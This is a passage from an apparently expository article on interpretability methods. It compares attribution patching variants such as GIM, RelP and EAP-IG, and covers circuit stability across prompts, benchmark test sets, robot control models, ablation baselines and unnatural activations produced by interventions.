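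GIM's third change applies RelP's half rule to the products inside attention as well as those in the MLPs. The main difference is that RelP blocks gradients through the attention weights, whereas GIM keeps them.

### Better circuits from worse estimates

A result in *When Attribution Patching Lies* seems to contradict this success. Zhang and Wang compared GIM with plain attribution patching on attention heads in 13 model-task combinations and found GIM significantly worse in 12. For the five heads with the largest effects, GIM raised the error on the recipient task from 18% to 55% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 31% in Llama. The exception was the later-year task in GPT-2, where GIM reduced the error by 2.7 percentage points but was still worse at identifying the top heads.

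Both findings can be true because the two tests measure different things. Zhang and Wang compare each estimate with the exact effect of changing one head in an otherwise intact network. In the normalisation example that effect is 0.4, so GIM's estimate of 0.6 is wrong. The benchmark replaces most of the network at once, which disables much of the compensation, so a score that ignores compensation can select better components. The metric min(1, h1 + h2) is an extreme case, because both single effects are 0. Attribution patching scores them correctly and therefore misses the circuit. Scores of 1/2 would find the circuit, even though they would be wrong about both effects.

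Zhang and Wang offer a similar explanation, but describe the contrast as one between connections and components. The difference between single and joint changes seems more fundamental, since it would remain if both tests used heads. Other differences could also contribute. Zhang and Wang measure a log probability, while the benchmark uses a difference in logits. They also mention only the softmax change when describing how they reproduced GIM, so it is unclear whether they included the other two.

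GIM did better in another of Zhang and Wang's tests, which used Pythia-410M and was not limited to the heads with the largest effects. The error for heads fell from 4.4% to 2.6%. For MLP neurons it fell from 35.2% to 31.4%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. They also took the neuron estimates before the nonlinearity, where most of the error is avoidable. A more direct test of the two methods would rank the same heads with each method and then remove the top heads together.

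### New samples and new prompts

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. Nikankin and colleagues observed that some connections get a positive EAP-IG score on one sample of prompts and a negative score on another sample from the same task. They therefore recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data. Suppose five resamples give these scores:

| Connection | Scores | Average |
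|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.30, 0.25, −0.20, 0.35, −0.15 | 0.11 |

Averages alone don't distinguish the two connections, but only A reliably supports the answer, so the method keeps A and discards B. Arad and colleagues suggest that this filtering makes circuits behave more like the whole model. But the entry combined this filtering with two other changes, so its scores don't show the effect of filtering alone.

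*Mechanistic interpretability as statistical estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2026) analyses the variance of EAP-IG's results. *When Attribution Patching Lies* cites it as evidence that EAP-IG is unstable when the prompts or its settings vary. On this view, a circuit is an estimate from a sample, so a single run without a measure of spread is weak evidence for any particular connection. The certificates of Anani and colleagues address part of the problem by identifying components that most runs would still select after a few changes to the data.

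Scores also vary between the benchmark's public test set and its private one, whose prompts researchers cannot see. For the easy science questions in Llama, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.11 on the public set and 0.20 on the private one. This difference is larger than the one between EAP and RelP in the table above. For the challenge questions, the CPR of EAP-IG-inputs fell from 0.98 on the public set to 0.31 on the private one, close to the 0.25 of random circuits, although its CMD was 0.22 on both.

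For the shared task, Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private-test results, but their figures for the older methods match the public-test results in *MIB*. On the recipient task in Qwen, the entry from Nikankin and colleagues has a CPR of 1.71. This is higher than the 1.63 listed for EAP-IG-inputs but lower than that method's private-test score of 1.73 in *MIB*.

Even small changes to the task can alter the scores. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, and scored over 79,000 connections in Gemma-2 2B on each. Sun then grouped subtasks whose scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.6, which gave about five groups. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different group from those with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed by more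 than 20 percentage points between some of these mirrored problems, which suggests that it handles them differently. The number of groups depends on the threshold, ranging from one at 0.4 to 64 at thresholds close to 1. Noise in the scores would also lower the correlations, so some divisions between groups may not reflect different mechanisms.

### Two robot models

Results can also change with the kind of model. The October 2026 test in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* covered two models. Attribution patching had a correlation of only 0.089 with activation patching in π0.5, a robot control model, but it closely tracked the measured effects in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7.

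Wulff and Cangelosi used the same procedure for both models. They sampled 10,000 steps from recorded robot tasks and altered the instruction in five ways, from swapping in a synonym to deleting it. They then restored the clean residual-stream activations in the part of the model that generates actions and measured how the error in the predicted movement changed. Reversed directions, such as "left" for "right", and missing instructions strongly affected both models.

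The models differ in how language reaches the action generator. In GR00T it enters through dedicated attention layers at regular intervals, and in π0.5 the action generator shares its attention with the language model at every layer. Wulff and Cangelosi only hypothesize that this difference is linked to where the effects occur, because the models differ in other ways too. Kramár and colleagues also got notably worse rankings on one task when patching in this direction, restoring clean activations, but that can't explain why the estimates worked for GR00T. These results are a reason to check a sample of exact effects in each new model.

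### The baseline changes the verdict

All these comparisons use interventions as the reference, and an intervention's result depends on its baseline. Suppose the metric is h1 + h2. The values of h1 and h2 are 4 and 3 on the clean prompt and 0 and 3 on the contrasting prompt, and each averages 2 over the dataset. The table shows the faithfulness of a circuit that contains only h1.

| Baseline | h1 | h2 | Faithfulness of h1 alone |
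|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Contrasting input | 0 | 3 | 4/4 = 1 |

The contrasting input gives h1 a perfect score because h2 is the same on both prompts. That score is correct if the aim is to explain why the two prompts get different answers, but not if the aim is to explain the metric's full value, because h2 supplies 3 of its 7 units. Mueller and colleagues make a related point about the recipient task. If the contrasting prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right person over a random name.

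The benchmark always evaluates circuits with contrasting inputs, which gives an advantage to methods that also use them to find the circuit. On the recipient task in GPT-2, EAP did best with contrasting inputs, with a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for the learned constants of optimal ablation. On the network with the known circuit, however, averages (0.78) and learned constants (0.77) did slightly better than contrasting inputs (0.73). Much of the apparent superiority of contrasting inputs may therefore come from matching the evaluation.

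One remedy is to repeat the evaluation with several baselines, as Arora and colleagues did when they confirmed their main findings with both average and zero baselines. Another is to use networks with known circuits, where the right answer does not depend on an intervention. The benchmark's example network has only six layers with four heads each, and researchers trained its circuit into it, so success there may not carry over to a large language model.

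Compensation also affects the reference, because activation patching on a single neuron measures the effect after the rest of the network has adjusted. Removing components in groups helps only if the groups include the backup components, and checking that requires a measure of completeness. The benchmark has no completeness score for its ordinary models, partly because Mueller and colleagues doubt the usual formula. Performance often collapses before an experimenter has removed the whole circuit, so a collapse is poor evidence that the circuit is complete.

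### Activations the network never produces

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that a combination of values can be unnatural even when each component is set to a value it really takes. This limits a common argument for contrasting inputs, which is that they supply such values, unlike zero or an average. Suppose that two neurons always stay within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that they are at (1, 0) on one input and (0, 1) on another. Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle, although each value is normal by itself. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of single neurons eventually leaves the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the neurons.

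Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer reads only h1 − h2, adding 1 to both neurons has no effect on it. But suppose the next layer also contains the unit

max(0, h1 + h2 − 1.5)

Inside the circle, h1 + h2 never exceeds 1.41, so this unit is always 0 on real inputs. At (1, 1) it becomes 0.5. The experimenter would then measure an effect through a route the network never uses, and could mistake it for confirmation of a hypothesis about h1. An unnatural state can also change behaviour in ways the chosen metric does not detect.

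Grant and colleagues found that three common techniques shift activations away from natural ones: adding an average difference between two groups of activations, substituting the reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, and swapping learned directions between inputs. They stress that a shift does not by itself invalidate a finding. But it does make large interventions harder to interpret, such as the experiments they cite that multiplied features by as much as 15.

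They propose an additional training penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, which keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. It reduced the shift in a language model with seven billion parameters without making the interventions less accurate, and a modified version improved results on unfamiliar data in small artificial tasks. They describe it as a first step. The penalty adjusts the directions along which a method intervenes, so it does not apply to patching a single neuron, where there are no such directions to adjust. For neurons, a researcher can instead compare the altered layer with activations from real inputs, or test whether the effect persists when the replacement value is closer to the original.
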